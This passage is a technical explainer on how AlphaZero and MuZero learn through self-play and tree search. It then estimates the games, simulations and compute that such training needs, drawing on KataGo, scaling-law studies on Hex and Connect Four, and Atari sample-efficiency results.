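# AlphaZero and MuZero: how much data they need and whether what they learn transfers

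## How AlphaZero and MuZero learn and plan

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from the London company DeepMind. Both start with random play and improve by practice, without studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules of each game alone. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

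MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the game's rules, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set new records for the mean and median score across 57 Atari 2600 video games.

AlphaZero and MuZero each combine a neural network with a tree search. The network quickly estimates which moves are good and which player is ahead. The search uses these estimates to look ahead, and its results become training data for the network. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. Anyone who wants such a planner for a new task therefore has to ask how much data the training will need and whether an existing network could reduce that amount.

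### States, actions, rewards, policies and values

AlphaZero and MuZero use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

A *state* is the situation in which a player must choose. In chess it includes the positions of the pieces and facts the board does not show, such as whether a king may still castle and how often the position has occurred. An *action* is a move. A *reward* is a number that the game returns after an action. Chess gives a reward only at the end of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), whereas most Atari games award points during play. The *environment* is the game itself, or the simulator that runs it. An environment and a reward together make a *task*, so chess where the aim is to lose all your pieces would be a different task from ordinary chess.

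A *policy* is a function that gives each available action a probability in a given state. A *value function* estimates the future reward, or the game result, expected from a state. AlphaZero computes both with one network:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p is the list of move probabilities, and v is a number between −1 and +1. For chess the network has 4,672 move outputs, enough to cover every kind of move from every square. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

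A value of 0 can mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which follows AlphaZero's design, instead has a value output that distinguishes wins, draws and losses, according to Lc0's *AlphaZero Primer*.

### One cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero produces its own training games by *self-play*, in which the current system plays both sides. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, using 800 simulations during training. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move.

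A *simulation* is one descent of this tree. It starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, which the network then evaluates once. The program stores the network's move probabilities on the new branches as *priors* (first guesses about which moves deserve attention) and adds the network's value estimate to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root. If the descent ends in checkmate or a draw, the program uses the exact result from the rules instead of the network's estimate.

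After the last simulation the program looks at how often the search took each move from the root, and turns these visit counts into a new policy, π. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, gave the rule:

π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and τ is a temperature parameter. With τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visits. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. Suppose White is in check and has only two legal moves, a bishop block and a king move. If 600 of the 800 simulations began with the bishop move and 200 with the king move, π at τ = 1 is 0.75 for the bishop move and 0.25 for the king move.

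The program then plays a move. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018) reproduces an outline of the algorithm in which the program draws the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts, and afterwards plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter. Both methods keep the games varied, since otherwise they might never include the moves that the network underrates.

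Training on π makes sense only if the search chooses better moves than the network does on its own. For Go the difference is very large. Silver and colleagues gave a fully trained AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, and 3,055 when the same network played its most probable move without search. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning. The network can therefore learn from better choices than its own, and as it improves, the searches it guides improve as well.

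When the game ends, the rules determine the result z. The program stores each position with its π and with z from the viewpoint of the player to move. If White wins, every position with White to move gets +1 and every position with Black to move gets −1. These labels are crude, because a player who stands well for fifty moves and then loses by a blunder gets −1 on the good positions too. Only the average over many games separates the good positions from the bad.

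The training job draws batches of stored positions and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's policy and the network's policy, which is the negative sum over all moves of π times the logarithm of p. The third is weight decay, which discourages the network from memorising its data by penalising large weights. Its coefficient, c, is 0.0001 in the pseudocode.

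If the network in the check example gave the bishop move a probability of 0.6 and the king move 0.4, estimated the value at 0.2, and White went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is −(0.75 × log 0.6 + 0.25 × log 0.4), or about 0.61 with natural logarithms. Its minimum is about 0.56, when p equals π. The update therefore pushes the value up towards 1 and the probability of the bishop move up towards 0.75.

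Self-play and training run at the same time as separate jobs. The training job saves a copy of the network every 1,000 updates, and the self-play machines load the latest copy for their next games. Finished games go into a store that holds the most recent million. AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network beat the old one by a set margin before producing games.

### How the search chooses which move to explore

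At every position on the way down, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far below move a, from the viewpoint of the player choosing. P(a) is the prior, N(a) the number of visits to the move, and N the number of visits to all moves from that position. The factor C varies slowly with the visits:

C = 1.25 + log((N + 19,652 + 1) / 19,652)

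At 800 visits the logarithm adds only 0.04, so C can be rounded to 1.25 for hand calculation. Inside the search, the pseudocode uses values from 0 (loss) to 1 (win), so an output of 0.2 on the −1 to +1 scale becomes 0.6.

The first part of the score favours moves that have done well so far. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks with each visit. Suppose the search has run 36 simulations from the position with the two replies to check, with these invented results:

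| Move | Prior P | Visits N(a) | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop blocks | 0.6 | 27 | 0.60 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 6 / 28 = 0.161 | 0.761 |
| King steps aside | 0.4 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.25 × 0.4 × 6 / 10 = 0.300 | 0.800 |

The next simulation takes the king move because nine visits are weak evidence against it, even though it has the lower prior and the lower average. Suppose the descent ends in a position worth 0.20 to White. The king move's average drops to (9 × 0.50 + 0.20) / 10 = 0.47, its visits rise to 10, and its score becomes 0.746. The bishop move's score rises slightly to 0.763 because the total number of visits has grown, so the following simulation takes the bishop move.

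Applying the rule hundreds of times concentrates the search on a few lines of play. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero keeps the tree search, the policy and the value. What changes is the content of the tree. In AlphaZero every node is a real chess position, which the rules compute from the previous position and a move. In MuZero every node is a *hidden state*, an array of numbers inside the network. Three functions produce and read these arrays, and DeepMind trained them together:

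- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). This turns the observations up to the present, o₁ to o_t, into the hidden state at the root.
- Dynamics: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k). This takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- Prediction: p^k, v^k = f(s^k). This takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

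The superscript k is the number of imagined steps from the present, so s³ is the hidden state after three imagined moves. In chess, h receives the last 100 board positions, which is enough history to predict draws correctly. In Atari, h receives the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them, and compresses them into a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell.

MuZero calls its representation function h once per search, at the root. Each simulation then descends through stored hidden states and, at the end, calls the dynamics function g at most once to create a new state and the prediction function f at most once to evaluate it. Schrittwieser and colleagues say a search takes the same order of computation as in AlphaZero.

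Training requires only that the hidden state support correct predictions of policy, value and reward, a property that researchers call value equivalence. The state need not encode the board or contain enough information to redraw it. The function g returns a single next state for each action, so it cannot directly represent a die roll or a shuffled deck. The 2019 paper left chance events to later work.

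Two additions let the search handle Atari. First, Q includes the rewards along the path, with later ones discounted. Second, the program rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the current tree, because game scores have no fixed range. Without this rescaling, the bonus in the selection rule would be far too small in some games and far too large in others.

### The five-step loss

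AlphaZero's network only needs to make accurate predictions for the position it is given. MuZero's network must also make them for positions it reaches only by applying its dynamics function g several times, so it is trained to make those predictions too.

The training job picks a position at time t from a stored game. The function h encodes it. The job then feeds g the next five actions from the stored game, one after another, which gives hidden states s¹ to s⁵. At each step f produces a policy and a value. The job compares them with the targets stored for the corresponding real position: the policy that the search found there, and the eventual result. MuZero never sees the board after the third move when it computes s³, yet the loss judges its outputs by what happened on that board. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with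 a learned model*, the journal version, wrote the loss as:

l = Σ(k=0 to K) l^p(π_(t+k), p^k) + Σ(k=0 to K) l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + Σ(k=1 to K) l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + c‖θ‖²

The terms l^p, l^v and l^r are the errors in policy, value and reward, u is the observed reward, and K is 5 in all the experiments. The reward sum starts at 1 because no action precedes the root, whereas the 2019 preprint started all three sums at 0. Each sampled position contributes six policy errors, six value errors and five reward errors. For chess, Go and shogi the reward error is omitted, since the only reward is the final result, which the value already predicts.

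In board games the value target z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last half an hour, so MuZero does not wait for the end. It adds up the next ten rewards and completes the sum with the value that the search estimated at that point:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ⁹u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰ν_(t+10)

The discount γ is 0.997, and ν is the search's value estimate. In Atari, the largest total score is 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis (Schrittwieser, 2020, *MuZero Intuition*), so squared errors would make the updates very uneven. MuZero therefore treats Atari values and rewards as a choice among 601 categories and measures error with cross-entropy.

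MuZero's model was trained on five-step sequences, but in Go it also worked in longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then allowed it up to 10 seconds a move, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. The two programs had different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the learned model, but a badly wrong model would be unlikely to gain strength from a hundred times more search. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suspected that the model was less accurate in Atari.

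### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules in three places during a search, and MuZero replaces all of them.

*State transitions.* AlphaZero applies each move to a copy of the game and gets the true next position. MuZero calls g.

AlphaZero removes illegal moves at every node of its search tree, while MuZero removes them only at the root. Deeper in the tree, MuZero's search can try illegal moves, such as a bishop jumping over a pawn. In practice, the network quickly learns to give such moves almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

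When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate on a descent through the tree, it stops there and records the true result. MuZero cannot check for checkmate inside the tree, so it may search past it. To handle this, MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, which teaches the network to keep predicting the same value from there on.

MuZero needs the real game for training, so the common description of it as a program that plays without knowing the rules is accurate only for its planning. In chess, an ordinary program must keep track of the board, make each chosen move, supply the legal moves in the current position, recognise when the game ends and report the result. A lecture at Harvey Mudd College gives much the same list and adds the points earned at each step in Atari. The designers also fix the form of the observations and the full set of possible actions in advance.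 For board games, they set the discount to 1 and assume that no reward comes before the end.

The list of legal moves at the root is the least essential of these. Replying to a reader of *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser wrote that MuZero can also work where the environment lets it try illegal moves, and that it then learns to avoid them because they lead to low values. MuZero cannot learn without the real game, because the game supplies every reward and observation in its training data.

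To use AlphaZero, a user must provide a simulator that it can copy mid-game and run forward along any line of play. MuZero needs only an environment that it can move forward one action at a time, without copying or rewinding it, which is all that a physical machine or a live service can offer.

### Experience, simulations and training steps

Three different quantities can stand behind a statement about how much training one of these systems needed.

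*Real experience* is what the system does in the actual game or simulator. It is measured in *environment steps*, each of which is one action, though researchers often count whole games instead. Atari papers usually count frames, the individual screen images. The program normally chooses an action once every four frames and repeats it in between, so 200 million frames are 50 million environment steps. *Sample efficiency* refers only to how little real experience a system needs to reach a given performance.

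A *simulation* is one descent of the search tree. It uses no real experience, because its moves are not played in the actual game, but it requires about one network evaluation.

A *training step* is one update of the network's weights on a batch of stored positions. AlphaZero's batches held 4,096 positions, and MuZero's held 2,048 in board games and 1,024 in Atari.

A self-play game of chess in which the two sides make 80 moves in total yields 80 environment steps and 80 stored positions. At 800 simulations a move, the game takes 64,000 simulations, and at Silver and colleagues' figure of 40 milliseconds a search, it takes a little over three seconds. It doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps, because the training job may draw a position from that game several times or never.

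The number of simulations per move, the amount of experience and the number of training steps can vary independently. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it still learned to play well with 6, fewer than the number of available actions. Using fewer simulations reduces the computation for each environment step but doesn't change the amount of experience per game. A variant called Reanalyze, which searches old positions again with a newer network, used 200 million frames per game instead of standard MuZero's 20 billion, but made the same million training steps.

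*Training compute* is the processor time or number of operations used in training. It includes both the evaluations made during simulations and the training steps. Elapsed time is a poor guide to it because many processors can run at once. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess, shogi and Go* gives about nine hours of training for chess, but 5,000 specialised processors played games in parallel during that time, completing 44 million in total.

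## Estimating the cost of self-play when the rules are known

A program that has the rules of a game can generate its own training data by playing against itself for as long as its processors run. Nobody has to collect data, so almost the entire cost of an AlphaZero run is computing, most of which goes into the searches during self-play.

Two sums give a first estimate for a new game:

games needed = training steps × batch size ÷ (moves per game × draws per position)

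play time = games × moves per game × time per search

"Draws per position" is the average number of times the training job uses a stored position. The time per search is the number of simulations multiplied by the time one simulation takes on the chosen hardware.

### AlphaZero's games, hours and hardware

In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported using 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks) to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Chess, shogi and Go each took 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions.

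| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Elapsed time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time per search (800 simulations) | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| TPU-hours available for play | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Longest average game that fits | 92 moves | 112 moves | 146 moves |

The last two rows follow from the others by arithmetic, and "moves" means single moves by either player.

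If an average chess game lasts 80 moves, 44 million games contain 3.52 billion moves, each with its own search. At 40 milliseconds a search, play takes 141 million seconds, or about 39,000 TPU-hours. The 5,000 chips supplied 45,000 TPU-hours in nine hours, so the estimate accounts for 87% of the capacity. An average of 60 moves would lower the estimate to about 29,000 TPU-hours.

This calculation assumes that each search runs on one TPU, and the published speeds support that. In matches, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second, or 20,000 per TPU. At that rate, 800 evaluations take 40 milliseconds, which matches the published time per search in training. The figures for shogi and Go also match.

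Self-play takes far more computation than training. The chess run needed about 2.8 trillion simulations, while its training job processed 2.87 billion positions, so the program made nearly a thousand network evaluations for every position it trained on. This is why 64 chips for training could keep up with the 5,000 that generated games. The training job drew each stored position only about 0.8 times on average. A run that used each position more often would need fewer games for the same number of training steps.

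For the 2018 paper, DeepMind trained AlphaZero on Go for 13 days instead of 34 hours. On 5,000 TPUs, this used 1.56 million TPU-hours, nine times the earlier amount. That would be enough for about 190 million games at the 2017 rate, or 140 million if the average game lasted 200 moves.

Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many during its chess training.

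The compute needed also depends on the target strength, since some purposes don't require the full run. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours and 300,000 training steps, or 20,000 TPU-hours of self-play. In shogi, it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours.

### Replications and KataGo

Other groups soon repeated the Go result on hardware that anyone can buy or rent. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Leela Zero, which relied on volunteers' computers, took several years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts ELF's total at 74 GPU-years and describes KataGo, a program that needed much less computation.

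KataGo's main run used an average of 26 to 27 V100s for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years. It played 4.2 million games, some of them on smaller boards. KataGo beat ELF's final network in 239 of 400 games when both used 1,600 simulations per move.

Wu estimated that KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of ELF's self-play computation and one-tenth of Leela Zero's. He counted network evaluations and weighted them by network size, which removes most of the effect of different hardware. He reconstructed the counts for ELF and Leela Zero from public data, and Leela Zero's is very approximate. Wu also gave AlphaZero's Go run as 41 TPU-years, which equals three days on 5,000 TPUs, but the run lasted thirteen days, which would be 178 TPU-years.

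KataGo saved computation partly by varying the length of its searches. A game provides a policy target at every move but only one result for learning the value. Short searches produce more games, and so more results, while good policy targets need long searches. KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of the moves and a fast search on the others, and it trained only on the positions with full searches. At the start, a full search had 600 simulations and a fast one 100, an average of 225 per move. The same computation therefore produced about 2.7 times as many games as it would have with a full search on every move.

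KataGo also forced the search to run some simulations of moves it had tried because of random noise. It then removed those simulations from the policy target unless the move had proved good, so the program could explore without teaching the network to play bad moves.

Other changes gave the network more to learn from each game. KataGo was also trained to predict the opponent's reply, the final score, and which player would own each point of the board. Errors in predicted ownership show which regions the network misjudged, information that the game's result alone doesn't provide. Wu also added global pooling, which lets the network take the whole board into account when evaluating one area, and input features specific to Go, such as how close a group of stones is to capture.

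Wu measured the effect of each change in shorter runs of about two days, each with one component missing. The table gives the factor by which training compute must increase to reach the same strength without that component.

| Component removed | Elo lost | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed fast and full searches | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and target pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
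| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific features and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to about 9.1. The two components that depend most on Go, in the last two rows, account for a factor of 2.6, and the four general ones for 3.6. Someone planning a run for another game can expect a factor closer to 3.6 at best. Wu thought 9.1 understated the total because the gains from several components were still growing when the short runs ended.

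KataGo also started with a small network, which was enough for the random early games, and moved to larger ones as it improved. By Wu's measure, one evaluation by the first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation as one by the last.

Gumbel AlphaZero, a 2022 variant from DeepMind researchers, cuts the number of simulations instead. AlphaZero's visit counts make a poor training target when the search is too short to try most of the legal moves. Gumbel AlphaZero samples a limited set of candidate moves at the root, divides the simulations among them, and repeatedly discards the weaker half. Its policy target uses the moves' estimated values instead of visit counts. If those estimates are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in expectation, even with fewer simulations than legal moves. Play time is proportional to the number of simulations, so a game with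 50 simulations per move would take one-sixteenth as long as one with 800. The time for the whole run would fall by less if the network then needed more games.

### Chess on eight GPUs

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the newest detailed figures for chess. Braun trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from random weights on one machine with eight GPUs for two and a half days, or 480 GPU-hours. The run produced 3.25 million games from about 100 billion simulations. By the estimate above, AlphaZero's chess run used 14 times as many games and 28 times as many simulations.

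The strength of the result depends heavily on the search at playing time. Braun rated the network against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on how many positions Stockfish could search:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

These ratings are on Braun's own scale. AlphaZero played a different version of Stockfish under different conditions, so the two runs can't be directly compared on how much self-play they needed to reach the same strength.

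Several of the ways Braun reduced compute follow from the two calculations at the start of this section. He allowed four training samples per new position, compared with fewer than one implied by AlphaZero's figures. In short trials, ratios of 4, 6.25 and 8 gave similar strength. The search grew from 300 simulations a move to 800 during the run, so the weak early games took less compute. The network grew too, and most of its layers used 8-bit arithmetic, which speeds up each evaluation. About half the games began from stored positions in which the search had found a plausible move that had not yet been played. Braun tested some parts more thoroughly than others and credits the result to the whole system.

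KataGo's mixture of fast and full searches did not help in chess. Braun tried full searches of 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and fast searches of 150 on the rest. The fast searches took 43% of the simulations but supplied no main training positions. Fast searches save more computation in Go, where games are long and each takes a lot of computation to finish. Chess games are shorter, and the network was already learning values well, so the extra game results did not make up for the lost policy targets.

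Braun also tried three ways to concentrate search where it mattered. The first was a simple rule that stopped the search once one move had most of the visits. He dropped it before a full test because, in old searches, it would often have stopped in contested positions, where more search helped most. The second, a learned predictor, gave more simulations to difficult positions. It made the policy targets more accurate on average, but the resulting networks were 60 to 100 Elo weaker than those from ordinary training. The third, a learned stopping rule inside the search, saved about 14% of the simulations but shortened the training cycle by only 3%, because much of the search already ran in parallel with training.

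These failures matter for budgeting because using fewer simulations lowers the total cost of training only if self-play is the bottleneck and the network still learns something new from the shorter searches. The second condition is hard to check without training a network to the end.

### How cost grows with strength and board size

A small experiment can often predict how much compute a larger one will need. Jones (2021) tested this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex works on a board of any width, so Jones could vary the difficulty without changing the rules. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

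For each board and amount of computation, Jones took the best rating that any model had reached. Between random play and perfect play, these best ratings followed a simple formula:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

C is the number of operations used in training, n is the width of the board, and a rating of 0 means perfect play. Setting the rating to 0 and n to 9 gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Jones's fastest run to near-perfect play on that board took a little under three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

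Under the formula, ten times the computation adds about 500 Elo, so a player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's largest board was 9 × 9. If the trend continued, perfect play on an 11 × 11 board would need 49 times as much computation, or about six days on the same card.

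Jones tested such extrapolation by fitting the formula only to small boards and predicting results on larger ones. The predictions were good and improved with each board he added. For a new task that comes in several sizes, this suggests measuring the trend on the smallest versions before training on the full problem.

The numbers themselves do not carry over to other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They expressed the expected score of player i against player j as:

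E = 1 / (1 + (C_j / C_i)^α)

C_i and C_j are the amounts of computation used to train the two players, each with the best network size for that amount. The exponent α was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, while Jones's Hex results correspond to about 1.3. A player trained with ten times its opponent's computation would therefore score about 78% in Connect Four or Pentago (a gain of 220 Elo) and about 95% in Hex (roughly 500 Elo). Neumann and Gros could not say why Hex was so different, but suggested the game itself or the design of the networks as possible reasons.

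They also worked out how to divide a budget between a larger network and more play. Let N be the number of parameters in the network. With unlimited training, strength rose as N^0.88 in Connect Four. With the best network for each budget, it rose as C^0.55. Strength must be the same by either route, so the best network size grows as:

N ∝ C^(0.55 / 0.88) ≈ C^0.62

With ten times the computation, the network should thus be about four times as large and train on about 2.4 times as many positions. Training a small network until its rating levels off wastes computation that a larger network could have used. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions.

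By this rule, AlphaZero's networks were far too small for the amount of computation DeepMind used. Neumann and Gros calculated that networks up to 100 times larger might have played better with the same amount of training computation. They suggested this only as a possibility, because chess, shogi and Go are much bigger games and AlphaZero used a different type of network. Small networks also have an advantage during play because the search can run more simulations per second.

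In some games, a larger network can play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that ratings in checkers and in Oware, a traditional African board game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Many different games of Oware and checkers end in the same few positions, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks predicted these late positions better than smaller networks did, but predicted the more important early positions worse. Anyone extrapolating from small networks should therefore test at least one large one.

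### Trading training against search

A user can make the program stronger with more training or with more search during play, and Jones measured how much of one can replace the other. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, ten times as much training reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. This substitution ends once the search is down to a single evaluation.

Suppose training takes T compute and all the searches the planner will ever make take L. In Hex, training ten times as much changes the total from T + L to 10T + L/15, which is a saving when L exceeds about 9.6 times T. A planner that will play only a few exhibition matches should therefore train briefly and search for longer, while one that will answer millions of requests should train for longer. The threshold is specific to Hex, but the same calculation works with any measured exchange rate between training and search.

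More search can bring diminishing returns. With Braun's chess network, going from 100 to 1,000 simulations added about 470 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added about 140.

### Strong play and perfect play

A budget based on winning games may be too low for tasks that need exactly correct decisions. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can find the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

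The researchers recorded 60 self-play games from three training runs for each version of the program and compared the moves with the solver's. They also trained a version with an extra loss term for predicting the solver's choices.

| Game | AlphaZero: best moves | AlphaZero: error-free games | With solver's help: best moves | With solver's help: error-free games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
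| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

Ordinary AlphaZero played Chomp correctly in sample games on square boards, where the first player has a simple winning strategy. On the non-square boards, it usually made a mistake on the first move. Even the version that made no errors in 60 games on the 10 × 11 board chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play, so it had learned the positions that follow from good play better than other positions.

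Kong and colleagues suggested that self-play can produce misleading game results. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent made mistakes. The network then learned to give those positions a high value. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) had reported similar trouble with Nim, in which players remove objects from heaps. Winning at Nim depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, a pattern that is hard for neural networks to learn, especially from noisy game results.

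Kong and colleagues trained on far fewer games than Neumann and Gros, which may explain why their Connect Four result seems to contradict that of Neumann and Gros, whose largest agents came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver. Kong and colleagues used 14,000 self-play games per run for Connect Four and 7,000 for Chomp. The settings that Neumann and Gros published imply about 2.6 million games for each fully trained Connect Four agent, more than 180 times as many.

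The tests also differed. Neumann and Gros counted wins, draws and losses. Kong and colleagues counted a move as wrong if their solver ranked another move higher, and the solver ranks moves higher for winning sooner or losing later. By that standard, a move that wins in ten turns instead of five is an error, although it doesn't change the result of the match. But some of the program's errors did change the result, including a first move that turned a won game into a lost one.

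The 2026 study thus shows only what short training runs produce, not whether longer ones would reach perfect play on the rectangular Chomp boards. Anyone who needs exact play can check for the problem with little computation by solving a small version of the task and comparing the planner's choices with the solution, including in positions the planner would not normally reach.

### Self-play without a search at every move

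Recent programs for games with hidden information have reduced the computation needed for training by leaving out tree search. Although these programs are related to AlphaZero and not versions of it, they show how much of the training computation goes to search.

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose types stay hidden from the opponent until they fight. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a program called Ataraxos to play it (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

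Its training took 163 million self-play games and 208 billion environment steps. That is nearly four times as many games as AlphaZero played in chess, but the whole system cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Self-play ran for a week on 16 H100s, a newer Nvidia GPU. A second network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, trained on four H100s for four more days. The total was about 3,100 GPU-hours.

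During self-play, Ataraxos picks each move from its policy without searching. A search of 800 simulations at every step would have required about 166 trillion evaluations, about 59 times the total for AlphaZero's chess run. The program searches only when it plays a real opponent. It then samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves, and adjusts its policy for that one decision.

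Sokota and colleagues also wrote a GPU simulator that processes millions of moves a second. Their program trained only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the results. Self-play training took about one-thirtieth of the games and one five-hundredth of the computing cost needed for an earlier Stratego program that had not reached the level of the best humans.

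A similar method worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their program for seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. It ranked first in all ten weekly tables of a two-month public trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator produces over 40 million frames a second on one GPU, so generating experience takes very little compute. A task whose simulator runs at only a few steps a second would not have that advantage, even if its network needed little compute.

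## Estimating the experience needed when the rules must be learned

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero cannot generate its experience from the rules, so its budget includes both real experience and computation. Most of MuZero's successors use more computation per environment step to reduce the number of steps they need.

### From ten years of play to two hours

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so the 20 billion frames per game in MuZero's main run equal about 10.6 years of continuous play. The Reanalyze variant used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days. Atari 100k, a benchmark for learning from little data, allows 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games. At four frames a step, that is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes, per game.

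To compare games with very different scoring, researchers use the human-normalised score:

score = 100% × (program − random play) / (human tester − random play)

Random play therefore scores 0% and the human tester 100%. Schrittwieser and colleagues published the two long runs in the table below. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the short one in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. They ran their own version of MuZero, with Reanalyze, on Atari 100k.

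| Run | Environment steps per game | Playing time | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 57 games | 5 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| MuZero Reanalyze, 57 games | 50 million | 39 days | 731% | 2,169% |
| MuZero Reanalyze, 26 games | 100,000 | 111 minutes | 23% | 56% |

Each of the long Atari runs took 12 hours on 40 third-generation TPUs, 32 for playing and 8 for training the network. That is 480 TPU-hours per game, or about 27,000 for all 57 games. Ye and colleagues give the number of TPUs as 64, which doesn't match the original paper. To fit 10.6 years of play into 12 hours, the system had to play about 7,700 times faster than real time. This kind of training isn't possible for a task that can't be sped up or run in many copies, whatever the computing budget.

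Board games needed much more hardware than Atari. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs for play and 16 for training, so two hours of a board-game run used more TPU time than four complete Atari runs. A board-game search runs 800 simulations, while an Atari search runs 50. Each Atari simulation also takes little compute for the size of the network, because the dynamics function, which runs in every simulation, is much smaller than the representation function, which runs once per search.

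Learning the rules of chess, Go or shogi did not visibly increase the amount of training data. MuZero sampled 2.05 billion positions in each game over a million training steps, compared with AlphaZero's 2.87 billion, although each of MuZero's samples also covered the next five positions.

### How Reanalyze buys experience with computing

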